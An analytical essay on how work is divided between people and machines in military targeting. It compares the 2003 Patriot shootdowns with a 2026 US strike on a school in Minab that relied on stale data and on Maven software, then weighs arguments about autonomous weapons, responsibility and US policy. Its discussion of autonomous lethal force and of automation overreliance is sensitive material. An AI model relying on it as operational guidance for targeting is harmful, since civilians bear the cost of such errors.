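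Public records don't yet show which use prevailed in Iran or Somalia. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the answer afterward affects the risk more than whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody questioned, and AI that copies the existing process can repeat those assumptions faster. To learn how it used the hours it saved, a force could record the staff time spent reviewing each target, the share of recommendations that people rejected, and what investigators later found at the site. Maven already stores the targets and the damage assessments, so keeping much of that record would take little extra work.

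## Investigations of two failures: Patriot in 2003 and Minab in 2026

Investigators of a failed strike can often establish who knew what and when, which campaign totals don't show. Two American failures are useful to compare because people and machines shared the work so differently. Patriot air defense crews in 2003 had about a minute to overrule a computer, while intelligence staff had years to correct a database entry before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab.

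### Patriot and its crew

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects objects, and its computer tracks them, classifies them by features such as speed and height, sends an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, ranks the threats and calculates when to fire. A few soldiers watch the results on screens in a cabin on a truck. In semi-automatic mode, the normal setting against aircraft, an operator has to order each launch. In automatic mode, which crews use against ballistic missiles, the computer fires unless someone stops it. The two modes are roughly levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale.

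On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad, covering such missiles worldwide. The aircraft did not answer the friend-or-foe query, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery had no link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew believed a missile was coming at them and fired, as their rules allowed.

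The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar. Nobody was hurt. On April 2, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

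The Defense Science Board examined Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Patriot had done very well against ballistic missiles, with nine successes in nine engagements, though one success was only probable. The board also found three shortcomings. The friend-or-foe system performed poorly, air defense units shared too little of what they saw, and the operating philosophy relied too much on the computer. The Army had trained operators to trust the software, which made sense against a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles and flew no aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new displays, software and training.

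John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, studied the crews' side of the problem for the Army. He blamed what he called undisciplined automation, in which designers automate functions, and crews use them, without working out how this affects the people in charge. He also found that training relied too much on drills. Crews practiced standard responses to standard threats and learned little about when the computer was likely to be wrong. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley argues that supervising such a system takes more expertise than operating a simpler one, and that a poorly trained crew in effect leaves the system fully automatic, whatever its setting. His argument is close to one of Bainbridge's ironies, and the loss of two aircraft supports it.

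### What each frame makes of the shootdowns

A defender of Fitts can say that the Army broke his rule twice. It had the computer tell friendly aircraft from missiles, which the computer did badly, and it gave people the job of monitoring, which Fitts had warned they do badly. The same reasoning explains the successes, since calculating an intercept in seconds is the kind of task the 1951 list assigns to machines. The defender's remedy would be to have the computer handle ballistic missiles and have people identify aircraft.

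The two modes already divided the work much like that. But the computer also did the earlier task of deciding which objects were missiles, so by the time the operators had to judge the Tornado, their screen already showed it as a missile. The planner's table would need a separate row for classification, and a person would have to be able to do that task in the time available with the information in the cabin.

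The joint view starts with that information. A person made the final decision to fire at the Tornado but had almost no basis for deciding otherwise. The symbol on the screen came from the computer's classification, the aircraft gave no reply, and no other unit could tell the crew what it saw. In the terms of the launcher example, *a* was probably close to 1, so the crew added little protection against this error. If Scharre's account is right, the F/A-18 shootdown was a failure of predictability, because the officer did not expect that an order to prepare would have the effect of an order to fire.

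This reading explains better than the first why a human decision did not save the Tornado, but it explains less about the friend-or-foe equipment. A working transponder would quite likely have saved the crew no matter how the Army had divided the work between people and machines, and fixing a transponder is an ordinary engineering task.

The two readings imply different remedies. If poor monitoring was the problem, shorter watches and better alarms should help. If the crews lacked grounds for disagreeing with the computer, they need practice with false tracks. Experience alone will not teach them, because there were two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, and a soldier could watch friendly aircraft for weeks without seeing the computer make a dangerous mistake. Instructors would have to simulate such mistakes far more often than they occur in war.

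### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood on ground that had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard. The school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times (2026). A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the wall to 2015 and the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026 summarized in Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* adds that anyone could have found the school on the internet.

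An American analyst reportedly noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in the tool that had no link to the authoritative target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the database, according to press reports that 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited in a letter to the Pentagon. Tim Kaine, one of the 25, wrote in a further letter that staff had repeatedly revalidated the school as a legitimate military target, and he asked what formal procedure an analyst has for raising such a concern (Kaine, 2026).

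The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. The Decoder reports that its automated replacement is years behind schedule and that at least one other intelligence database, besides the analyst's tool, had never been connected to MIDB. Some target data was already 10 or 20 years old during the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s.

In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former defense official describes the normal routine. Specialist analysts designate a building years in advance, under several layers of oversight, and perhaps nobody reviews it again until a commander considers striking it. That last review was therefore the main chance to catch the error.

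Two things could have prompted a fresh check of the intelligence. One was target vetting, which is optional in US doctrine, and it remains unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. The other was a set of warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The platform on which staff develop targets contained these warnings, according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to Zachary Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, which cites two sources for the motive.

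### The morning of the strike and the count of the dead

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, the school was closing early. Many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first call to collect their children and the attack. A surviving teacher remembered the first missile hitting the school's steps at about 11:16 a.m. and a second striking less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026). A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area. Most accounts give two missiles, though the legal analysis at Just Security gives three. According to that analysis, suspicion quickly fell on the United States because fragments and video pointed to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which no other country in the war is known to operate.

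Sources differ on the number of dead.

| Source | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157, all identified by name | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| U.S. Senate letter, July 2026 | At least 175 | About 120 |

The prosecutor's figure replaced an earlier official total of 168. Some Western outlets still repeat Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults, which the prosecutor's list contradicts. Airwars has the most careful count, because its researchers looked for independent evidence of each name. Its earlier count was 152 dead, including 117 children, before more names could be confirmed. The pupils on the prosecutor's list were 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school.

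A preliminary US inquiry soon found that American forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon then appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate, and he submitted a report in April. Central Command kept the report for further examination. As of early July, no one had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts review all the relevant imagery. Cohen's sources called this omission unprecedented for such a notable strike, while a US official said the investigation was meant to replace that stage. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the findings would not be released until after the November 3 elections. They were still unreleased on November 26, when O'Connor wrote about the case.

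Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously, and some of them worked for organizations that could be blamed.

### People, software or the lack of staff

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, makes the strongest case that people were at fault. His sources, former officers and others familiar with the campaign, said the compound was a deliberate target from a list that the United States had built over decades. They said AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, and that human analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and either missed the public information about the school or failed to enter it. The sources thought AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can process far more images and documents than people can.

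That last claim is plausible, but nobody had tested it on the Minab images. Albergotti wrote in March, before the reports about the 2019 note and the bypassed warnings. If those reports are right, at least one person saw the change, and the more serious human failures came later.

Bloomberg's September investigation, as Erfan summarizes it, gives three causes that made each other worse: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. Erfan's headline mentions only the last. With more than 1,000 targets to strike on the first day, staff used Maven to cut preparation and vetting from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on the site, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that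 nothing showed its software was at fault.

The evidence that AI chose the school is weak. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* mentions an AI-generated target list but calls the software's role in this strike unclear. That list and the decades-old one may both have existed, because Maven can rank sites that people entered long ago. The evidence that staff relied on the software to catch old data is stronger, because it comes from officials involved in the review and describes a specific mistaken expectation. But that expectation made a difference only if someone would otherwise have checked the data.

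The reason for the time pressure is also unclear. A building can't be moved within the hour, as a launcher may be, and the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. But Erfan writes that the order for such an extensive assault came only in the last days of February. Staff could have had weeks to work on some of the targets but very little time for the full list.

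The civilian-protection team at Central Command had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian-protection official reviewed the Minab site. Across the Pentagon, a cut of about 90 percent had left fewer than 20 people doing this work. ProPublica describes the end of the program through Wes Bryant, a former adviser whom the government had forced out the previous spring. If the team had tried to review 1,000 targets in two weeks, working eight hours every day, ten people could have spent about 67 minutes on each target, and one person less than seven. Even seven minutes might have been enough to find the school's website. But the larger team might just as well have spent its time on methods and training, so keeping it would not have guaranteed a review of this site.

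### The case for giving change detection to a machine

Fitts would see Minab as a case of people doing a task better suited to machines. Comparing thousands of old satellite images with new ones is repetitive work that people do slowly and get tired of. Machines don't tire of it, and Albergotti's sources said the military already had software for this. But in common practice, a person reviewing the target had to notice an anomaly before sending the image to the software for a closer look, so the software's use depended on people, who are worse at noticing changes.

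An invented example shows how much the order could matter. Suppose five of 1,000 sites have turned from military to civilian use. Reviewers on their own notice one in five of these changes, and the software detects nine in ten of the changes at sites it examines. It also flags one in ten of the sites with no important change.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Images the software examines | Changed sites it detects, of 5 |
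|---|---|---|
| Reviewer first, then software | Only those with a suspected anomaly | 0.9 |
| Software first, then reviewer | All 1,000 | 4.5 |

In the second arrangement, reviewers would check about 104 flagged sites. At half an hour each, this would take 52 hours, which is little for a war that took weeks to plan. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts go further and suggest automatically comparing sites with public services such as Google Maps. That would suit Minab well, since people can tell what a building is from a map label or a website, but not from a new wall.

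However, the result would have depended on which images a program compared. The imagery behind the strike was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall, the entrances and the soccer pitch were all there by then, so a program that compared this image with one from 2026 might have found hardly any change. It would have needed the image on which analysts based the original classification, from 2013 or earlier, or the ability to recognize a school without any comparison. If the reported dates are right, a person who checked the old image for a school could also have identified it.

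Fitts's advice to have machines monitor people may fit the case even better than his list. The targeting platform did monitor the age of the intelligence, but it only issued warnings. It could have held every target that carried a warning until someone re-verified it. If 400 of 1,000 targets had carried warnings and each had needed an hour's work, twenty analysts could have checked them all in 20 hours. A commander might still have had the power to override a hold, but only for a particular building, which is harder than approving a whole list.

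### Knowledge that one part held and another never received

Someone who takes the joint view would first note that detection had already succeeded, since in 2019 the organization as a whole knew, in some sense, that the site had become a school. It attacked the school seven years later because the people who knew this had no working connection to the people who decided. The table lists what each part of the organization reportedly had.

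| Part of the system | What it had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Evidence that the site had become a school | The note stayed in an unlinked tool |
| Later reviewers | The site's entry and some imagery | They renewed the classification |
| Target database | The old naval classification | Nobody entered a correction |
| Target-development platform | Warnings about old intelligence | Commanders bypassed them |
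| Staff who used Maven | A target that looked ready | Some assumed that the software would flag stale data |
| Civilian-protection staff | The task of looking for civilian sites | One person remained, and nobody from the team reviewed the site |

On this reading, better detection would have helped only if its findings had led to corrections in the database. In the invented example, the software detects 4.5 of the five changed sites. If only half of those findings lead to a correction, about 2.3 sites come off the list and the rest stay on. A source told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had also detected the changes at Minab, but that the finding never reached the database. This may be another description of the 2019 note. If the source meant automatic detection, the school remained a target even though a machine had already done the job that the Fitts planner wants to give it.

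The fifth row of the table shows why the joint view requires predictability. Palantir did not consider its software responsible for finding bad intelligence, but some of the staff did. Each expectation was reasonable by itself, and scoring Maven or the analysts separately would not have revealed the gap between them. Maven's later ability to flag inconsistencies closes part of this gap.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, holds people responsible even when they rely on a network of tools. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts. A commander can therefore have a clear duty to verify a target but too few trained people to do it.

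Communication seems to have broken down in a similar way after the strike. Investigators interviewed the service members involved, but according to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews. Meanwhile, other commanders, who would have benefited most from the warning that the database contained outdated entries, kept attacking targets in Iran.

The coactive reading fits the published facts of Minab better than the Fitts reading does, mainly because of the 2019 note. If that note did not exist, the Fitts reading would be more natural. The bypassed warnings fit both readings about equally well, because a Fitts planner sees people overruling a machine at something it does better, while a coactive designer sees a warning that nobody had to answer.

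### One school among a thousand targets

These cases show how targeting can fail. A person can approve a machine's error even in a system designed to let people prevent it, and a correct observation can go unused for seven years while reviewers confirm the opposite. Neither a final human decision nor several layers of review rules out such errors.

These two cases show very little about how often the mechanism operates. If the school was the only error among the first day's 1,000 targets, which is a generous assumption, ordinary statistics would put the underlying rate anywhere between about one in 40,000 and one in 180. Nobody outside the military has checked the other 999 targets, so even this range depends on a guess. The Minab strike also can't show whether AI made such errors more or less common. O'Connor recalls that the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988,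 killing 290 people, with little or no AI involved.

Hindsight makes the whole-system explanation look stronger than it is. Investigators who work backward from the ruined school will find every unlinked tool, skipped step and unfilled post. A large organization always has plenty of these, and most never contribute to a disaster. The US official who defended the delay told CNN that the failures went back years and through many layers. That is probably true, but it is probably also true of the targets that turned out to be correct. Investigators can also keep expanding what they count as part of the system, from the analyst's tool to the late replacement of the database and then to the priorities of successive governments.

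The Fitts explanation also benefits from hindsight, though to a lesser extent. We now know that the software should have looked for a wall and a soccer pitch, but before the strike it would have had to look for every sign that any of 1,000 sites had changed its use.

A comparison with other targets would be a fairer test. Investigators could draw 200 of the first day's targets at random, establish what each site was, and look for the faults they found at Minab. If commanders had bypassed warnings on 80 of the sites and 79 of those were still military, bypassing a warning would be a common fault that seldom leads to a wrong strike, though still worth fixing given what happened at Minab. If they had bypassed warnings on only two, the bypassed warning at the school would be much stronger evidence that this decision contributed to the strike. The sample should also include sites that staff took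 off the list before the war because a school or clinic was recognized in time. Those cases would show which checks work and whether a person or a machine usually caught the error.

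## What the two frames imply for full autonomy and responsibility

If an audit of the Iran targets showed that machines had caught most of the errors, a planner who follows Fitts would have a reason to give machines that job too. The same reasoning, applied to every task in a strike, leads to a weapon that nobody supervises:

1. Each task in a strike should go to whichever performs it better, a person or a machine.
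2. Machines will come to perform all these tasks better than people, including perceiving the target and judging whether to attack it.
3. Nothing else about a strike requires a person.
4. So people should leave the loop.

The "loop" is the series of decisions that leads to an attack. In Wood's (2026) terms, a person is in the loop if they have a direct part in the decision, and on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself but they can override it. A weapon is off the loop if nobody can guide or stop it after launch.

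Fitts never drew this conclusion, though Jordan's paradox suggested it in 1963. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false. People seldom state the third premise, which is probably the weakest.

### How much of the human column is left

The 1951 report listed six abilities in which people surpassed machines. Each advantage has since disappeared or become disputed, but there is much less public evidence about targeting than about AI in general.

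| Ability credited to people in 1951 | Where it stands | What nobody has publicly shown for targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Fallen, where a suitable sensor exists | How often software finds what people miss over a whole campaign |
| Perceiving patterns | Contested, since people still do better on bare outlines | Current accuracy against decoys and camouflage |
| Improvising | Contested, since the best DASH-3 tool outplanned people even with some unusual problems in the mix | Performance against an enemy who adapts to the software |
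| Storing information and recalling what is relevant | Storage has fallen, recall is contested | Finding the one relevant note in databases that nobody has linked |
| Reasoning inductively | Contested, since software now learns general patterns from examples | Inferring what a launcher's crew intends |
| Exercising judgment | Contested | Weighing civilian harm against military advantage |

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022), a chapter on responsibility for civilian deaths, sorts targeting AI by whether it perceives, remembers, understands, imagines or reasons. These abilities cover most of the human column of a Fitts list. Devitt thinks software may come to assess targets more reliably than people can, partly because it can combine kinds of data that human senses don't register, such as infrared. That is a forecast, and none of the trials described earlier compared software with experienced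 officers on the whole decision to attack.

Some soldiers doubt that machines will ever make that decision well. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that AI "computes; it does not judge" and should not make lethal decisions in close ground combat, although autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

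The story only weakly supports the second half of that conclusion. A leader with good information and elite troops judged wrongly, and Ramos accepts that software able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. A planner needs to know how often a person and a machine would each fire at the wrong people, which is separate from the philosophical question of whether software can truly judge. There seems to be no published comparison of those error rates for a street fight.

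### Better on average

Even if the second premise came true on average, the first would still mislead a planner who treated "deciding whether to attack" as a single task.

| Where the decision arises (invented figures) | Decisions | Wrong decisions by people | Wrong decisions by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert or sea | 900 | 36 (4%) | 9 (1%) |
| Towns | 100 | 6 (6%) | 12 (12%) |
| All | 1,000 | 42 (4.2%) | 21 (2.1%) |

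The machine makes half as many errors as people overall, but giving it every decision would cause six more wrong attacks in towns than leaving decisions there to people. Dividing the decisions by place brings the total down to 15.

A defender of Fitts can accept all this and split the task into two rows of the list. The argument then supports autonomy at sea long before it supports autonomy in a village, which is close to what Ramos recommends. But someone has to decide which row each case belongs in, and an enemy who knows the rule can move a launcher from the desert into a town.

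If the machine did better in both rows, this objection would disappear, but its errors could still be more concentrated in time. When 100 crews each make occasional mistakes, the mistakes are spread over months, and commanders can correct some of the causes in that time. A flaw in one program that controls 100 weapons can cause all its wrong attacks in an afternoon. A planner might reasonably accept a slightly higher average error rate to avoid that risk.

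### Answering for a death

The third premise would be true if responsibility were one more task to hand over. Devitt borrows a list of five meanings of "responsibility". Causal responsibility belongs to whatever made an event happen, which may be a machine or a gust of wind. Role responsibility is a duty to do something, such as checking for civilians, and a planner can allocate it. Moral responsibility concerns who must answer for a death, and legal responsibility who is liable for it. Virtue responsibility concerns how trustworthy a person or organization is.

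Fitts's method of assigning each task to whoever performs it better doesn't work for moral or legal responsibility, because nobody can be "better" at being responsible. A court doesn't choose a defendant by comparing abilities. Ramos told the company commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own, which was true even though the decision was bad.

Machines may do some of the tasks connected with responsibility better than people. Software can keep a complete record of what it detected and when, while an officer's memory of a firefight will be poor. But the record only helps people decide who should be held responsible. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, points out that international law is built around human accountability and needs people it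 can apply to.

So the third premise is false, but that doesn't mean a person decides when the weapon fires. A commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall may be responsible for what it hits, as an artillery commander is for what a shell hits.

Bode also reports Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz's objection that systematic and routine killing with AI erodes the moral agency of both the people who use force and those they attack. If they are right, a machine's better score can't justify handing it the decision. But the objection applies just as strongly to an officer who approves a list of targets at a few seconds each, so it is a reason to worry about routine killing in general, not only about fully autonomous weapons.

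### The work that autonomy moves elsewhere

The joint cognitive systems school has its own reason to reject the third premise. In 2013, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, David Woods and Matthew Johnson, whose other work includes the un-Fitts list and coactive design, published *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. The first four myths are that autonomy is a single scale, that levels of autonomy are a sound basis for planning development, that autonomy is a component one can simply install, and that "autonomous systems" really are autonomous. The last three are that full autonomy ends the need for people and machines to collaborate, that more autonomous machines simply replace or multiply people, and that full autonomy is both possible and always desirable.

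Suppose a drone searches for a launcher and attacks it without further orders. People still have to choose the area and the hours, define what counts as a launcher, load the list of protected sites and decide to launch the drone. Others maintain it, assess the damage and investigate mistakes, such as a strike on a fuel truck. Some of this work is new, and some of it is harder than before. For example, setting the limits of a six-hour search is harder than approving a single target, because the officer has to imagine everything the drone might meet instead of understanding one place at one moment.

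Wood, citing the researcher Merel Ekelhof, observes that with ordinary weapons, standard procedures, limits on deployment and targeting parameters have always spread control over many people. Bode cites a later study by Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli for the "life-cycle" view, which counts decisions from a weapon's research and testing through to its retirement as part of human control. On this view, the last person involved before the explosion may control very little. Someone watching the missile fly toward the school in Minab, with only the target file to go by, would have had no reason to stop it.

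The joint view doesn't by itself require a person at the moment of firing. A person at the trigger helps the system keep control if the facts may change after launch, the person would notice, and there is time to act. Otherwise, the force may do better to have that officer work on the search area. Many critics of autonomous weapons use the language of joint systems, but it may support their position less than they want.

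### Setting the limits before launch

In the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, uses similar reasoning to defend off-the-loop weapons. Wood argues against a strong version of the demand for "meaningful human control", a phrase that Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined and applied to individual attacks. Wood says a rule requiring direct control of each attack would also ban missile defenses that armed forces have used for decades, because these often work without a person in or on the loop.

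Wood's alternative is to exercise control before launch, in three ways. The hardware sets some limits, since a drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Commanders set others by choosing the place and time. They can also specify what the weapon must detect before it attacks, for example by requiring several kinds of sensor to agree or by loading markings it must never strike. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write these rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that only the policy loop has to contain a person.

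The main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when tanks may be moving but farmers are probably asleep. If they know about the weakness and launch it next to a construction site anyway, they still control the weapon and are to blame for using it badly.

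The launcher example shows how strong this argument can be. An off-the-loop weapon with the same software would attack all 20 or so false targets, compared with about eight if a reviewer who saw the label checked them first. But 18 of the 20 came from the 90 vehicles that look like launchers. If the staff could confine the weapon to places where none of those vehicles go, it would attack fewer than two false targets, even with nobody checking.

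The result depends on no more fuel trucks entering the area. If nine drive in, the expected number of false targets doubles to 3.6. The weapon also cannot strike launchers outside the area, and some will be parked where the fuel trucks are. Inside the area, even a reviewer who accepted 40 percent of false flags would cut the expected number of false targets from 1.8 to 0.7. Limits can therefore sometimes protect civilians better than a reviewer can, but a reviewer is still worth having where there is time for one.

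Limits also weaken with time. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each hour that civilians enter an area. The chance that they arrive is about one in 6,000 during a shell's one-minute flight and about one in 17 during a drone's six-hour search. Wood says that precautions will probably have to become more extensive as the gap between release and impact grows, but denies that distance or delay can in itself undermine control. That is defensible if control means that somebody remains to blame, but such control would give little protection to a family that moved into the area in the fifth hour.

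Wood concedes that the defense assumes users who act in good faith and know their weapon well, and that it does not cover weapons that keep learning in the field. Wood also does not intend it as a case for fielding autonomous weapons.

Wood calls a machine "will-extending" if it carries out what a competent user has decided, and "will-offloading" if the user defers to what it recommends. An autonomous weapon can be will-extending, while decision-support software that only advises can be will-offloading even if people make every final choice, because its recommendation arrives first and shapes what they think. In the notation of the launcher example, *a* is close to 1 for someone who has offloaded their will.

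This is a serious challenge to governments that promise to leave final decisions to people. But the line between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is less clear than Wood's examples suggest. An officer may pick the grid square for an autonomous weapon because planning software ranked it first. The officer is still in the policy loop but has offloaded the policy to the software. Wood accepts that design and training affect how people use decision-support systems, and the same must be true of the software they use to set a weapon's limits.

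### Who is left to blame

Bode and Wood both doubt that a person at the end of the process guarantees control, but they disagree about what this means for responsibility. Wood thinks responsibility stays clear because whatever the weapon does can be attributed to the people who set the limits. Bode thinks that agency, the capacity to decide and act, becomes distributed between people and machines and arises from how they interact. If so, it may be hard to say whose decision a strike was.

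Blame may then fall on the wrong person. Bode uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a process they had little control over, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Devitt calls such people "cooked", meaning good soldiers whom the institution has put in a position where they can't make good decisions. Armies have usually blamed civilian deaths on bad soldiers, who kill civilians deliberately, or mad ones, who have broken down mentally under stress.

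Devitt's conditions for blame help separate these cases. The person's action must have caused the harm or contributed significantly to it, and must have been intentional, reckless or negligent. Three more conditions are that the person understood the situation, could intervene and was free to decide. Ignorance is an excuse only if the person didn't bring it on themselves. The table applies these three conditions to people who might be involved in a wrong strike.

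| Person | Understood the situation? | Able to intervene? | Free to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer given 20 seconds to approve a target | Barely, having seen only a label | Yes, by refusing | Formally, but under pressure to keep pace |
| Commander who set the 20-second limit | Should have known it was too short | Yes, by approving fewer targets | Largely |
| Planner who set an autonomous weapon's search area | Knew the area as it was before launch | Only until launch | Yes, unless software chose the area |

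Under these conditions, the officer who gave the final approval may be the least to blame. The commander probably bears more blame, though a prosecutor looking for the person who pressed the button would start with the officer.

Devitt goes further and treats the armed force itself as morally responsible, following the political scientist Neta Crawford, who separates genuine accidents from "systemic" harm to civilians that comes from rules, procedures and training. Devitt acknowledges the objection that an organization can't feel guilt. In practice, a force that accepts blame as a whole may discipline nobody and change nothing.

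Blame doesn't have to disappear when many people share the work, since courts and accident investigators regularly deal with harm caused by several people. Blame is harder to assign when everyone did their own part reasonably and the harm came from how the parts combined. To prevent that, a force could name a person responsible for each limit on an autonomous weapon, record what they knew when they set it, and give them the power to change it. This is a kind of function allocation, but it assigns duties by authority and knowledge instead of test scores. The joint view explains well why such a record is necessary, but it doesn't determine who should be named for each limit.

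### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, was revised in 2023 and requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision still left it unclear what level is appropriate. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

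The detailed requirements fit the joint view better than the Fitts list, even though the phrase itself seems to reserve judgment, the last entry in Fitts's human column, for people. Operators must get clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Developers must test the weapon against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stop or request an operator's input. These requirements are close to observability, directability and predictability in coactive design, and none of them requires a person to act at the moment of firing.

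Fitts's reasoning is easier to see in the exemptions, where the department in effect lets machines take over when speed matters most. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle can skip this review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment.

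British doctrine is more openly Fittsian. Bode quotes a 2018 Ministry of Defence concept note that bases the choice of which tasks to automate on what people and machines each do best, and sees the same thinking behind American talk of human-machine teams. Other allies use different wording, and The Cove, the Australian Army's professional site, identifies three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners.

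The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which would seem to include software that only recommends targets. If so, a headquarters could comply fully while its officers approve such recommendations in seconds. If Wood is right about offloading, the American directive is strictest about machines that may preserve human control and does not cover some that may weaken it.

### The revision of 2026

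NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that President Trump's June order set an early September deadline for an update. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new text by early December.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI that respects the chain of command, but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. It does require all AI in national security to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can correct an off-the-loop weapon during its attack, so this definition would permit such weapons only if changing their limits before the next launch counts as corrective action.

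Members of Congress have pushed for more explicit protection. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill meant to keep people in authority over lethal force. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" would not settle the matter, because Wood's commander is also ultimately responsible, even after setting the limits and losing contact with the weapon.

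The Pentagon has moved toward wider use of AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. It also reports that the department later took coercive measures against Anthropic, which refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

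A gap in the current rules would matter more if such a command fielded large numbers of drones. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and it needs no senior review. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether they still count as the selected group. If they do, the swarm may hunt them one by one and remain semi-autonomous, although the drones now have to work out which vehicles belonged to the formation. If they don't, nobody has selected the new targets, and it is unclear whether the commander who approved the formation as a target would be responsible if a drone hit a farmer's bulldozer.
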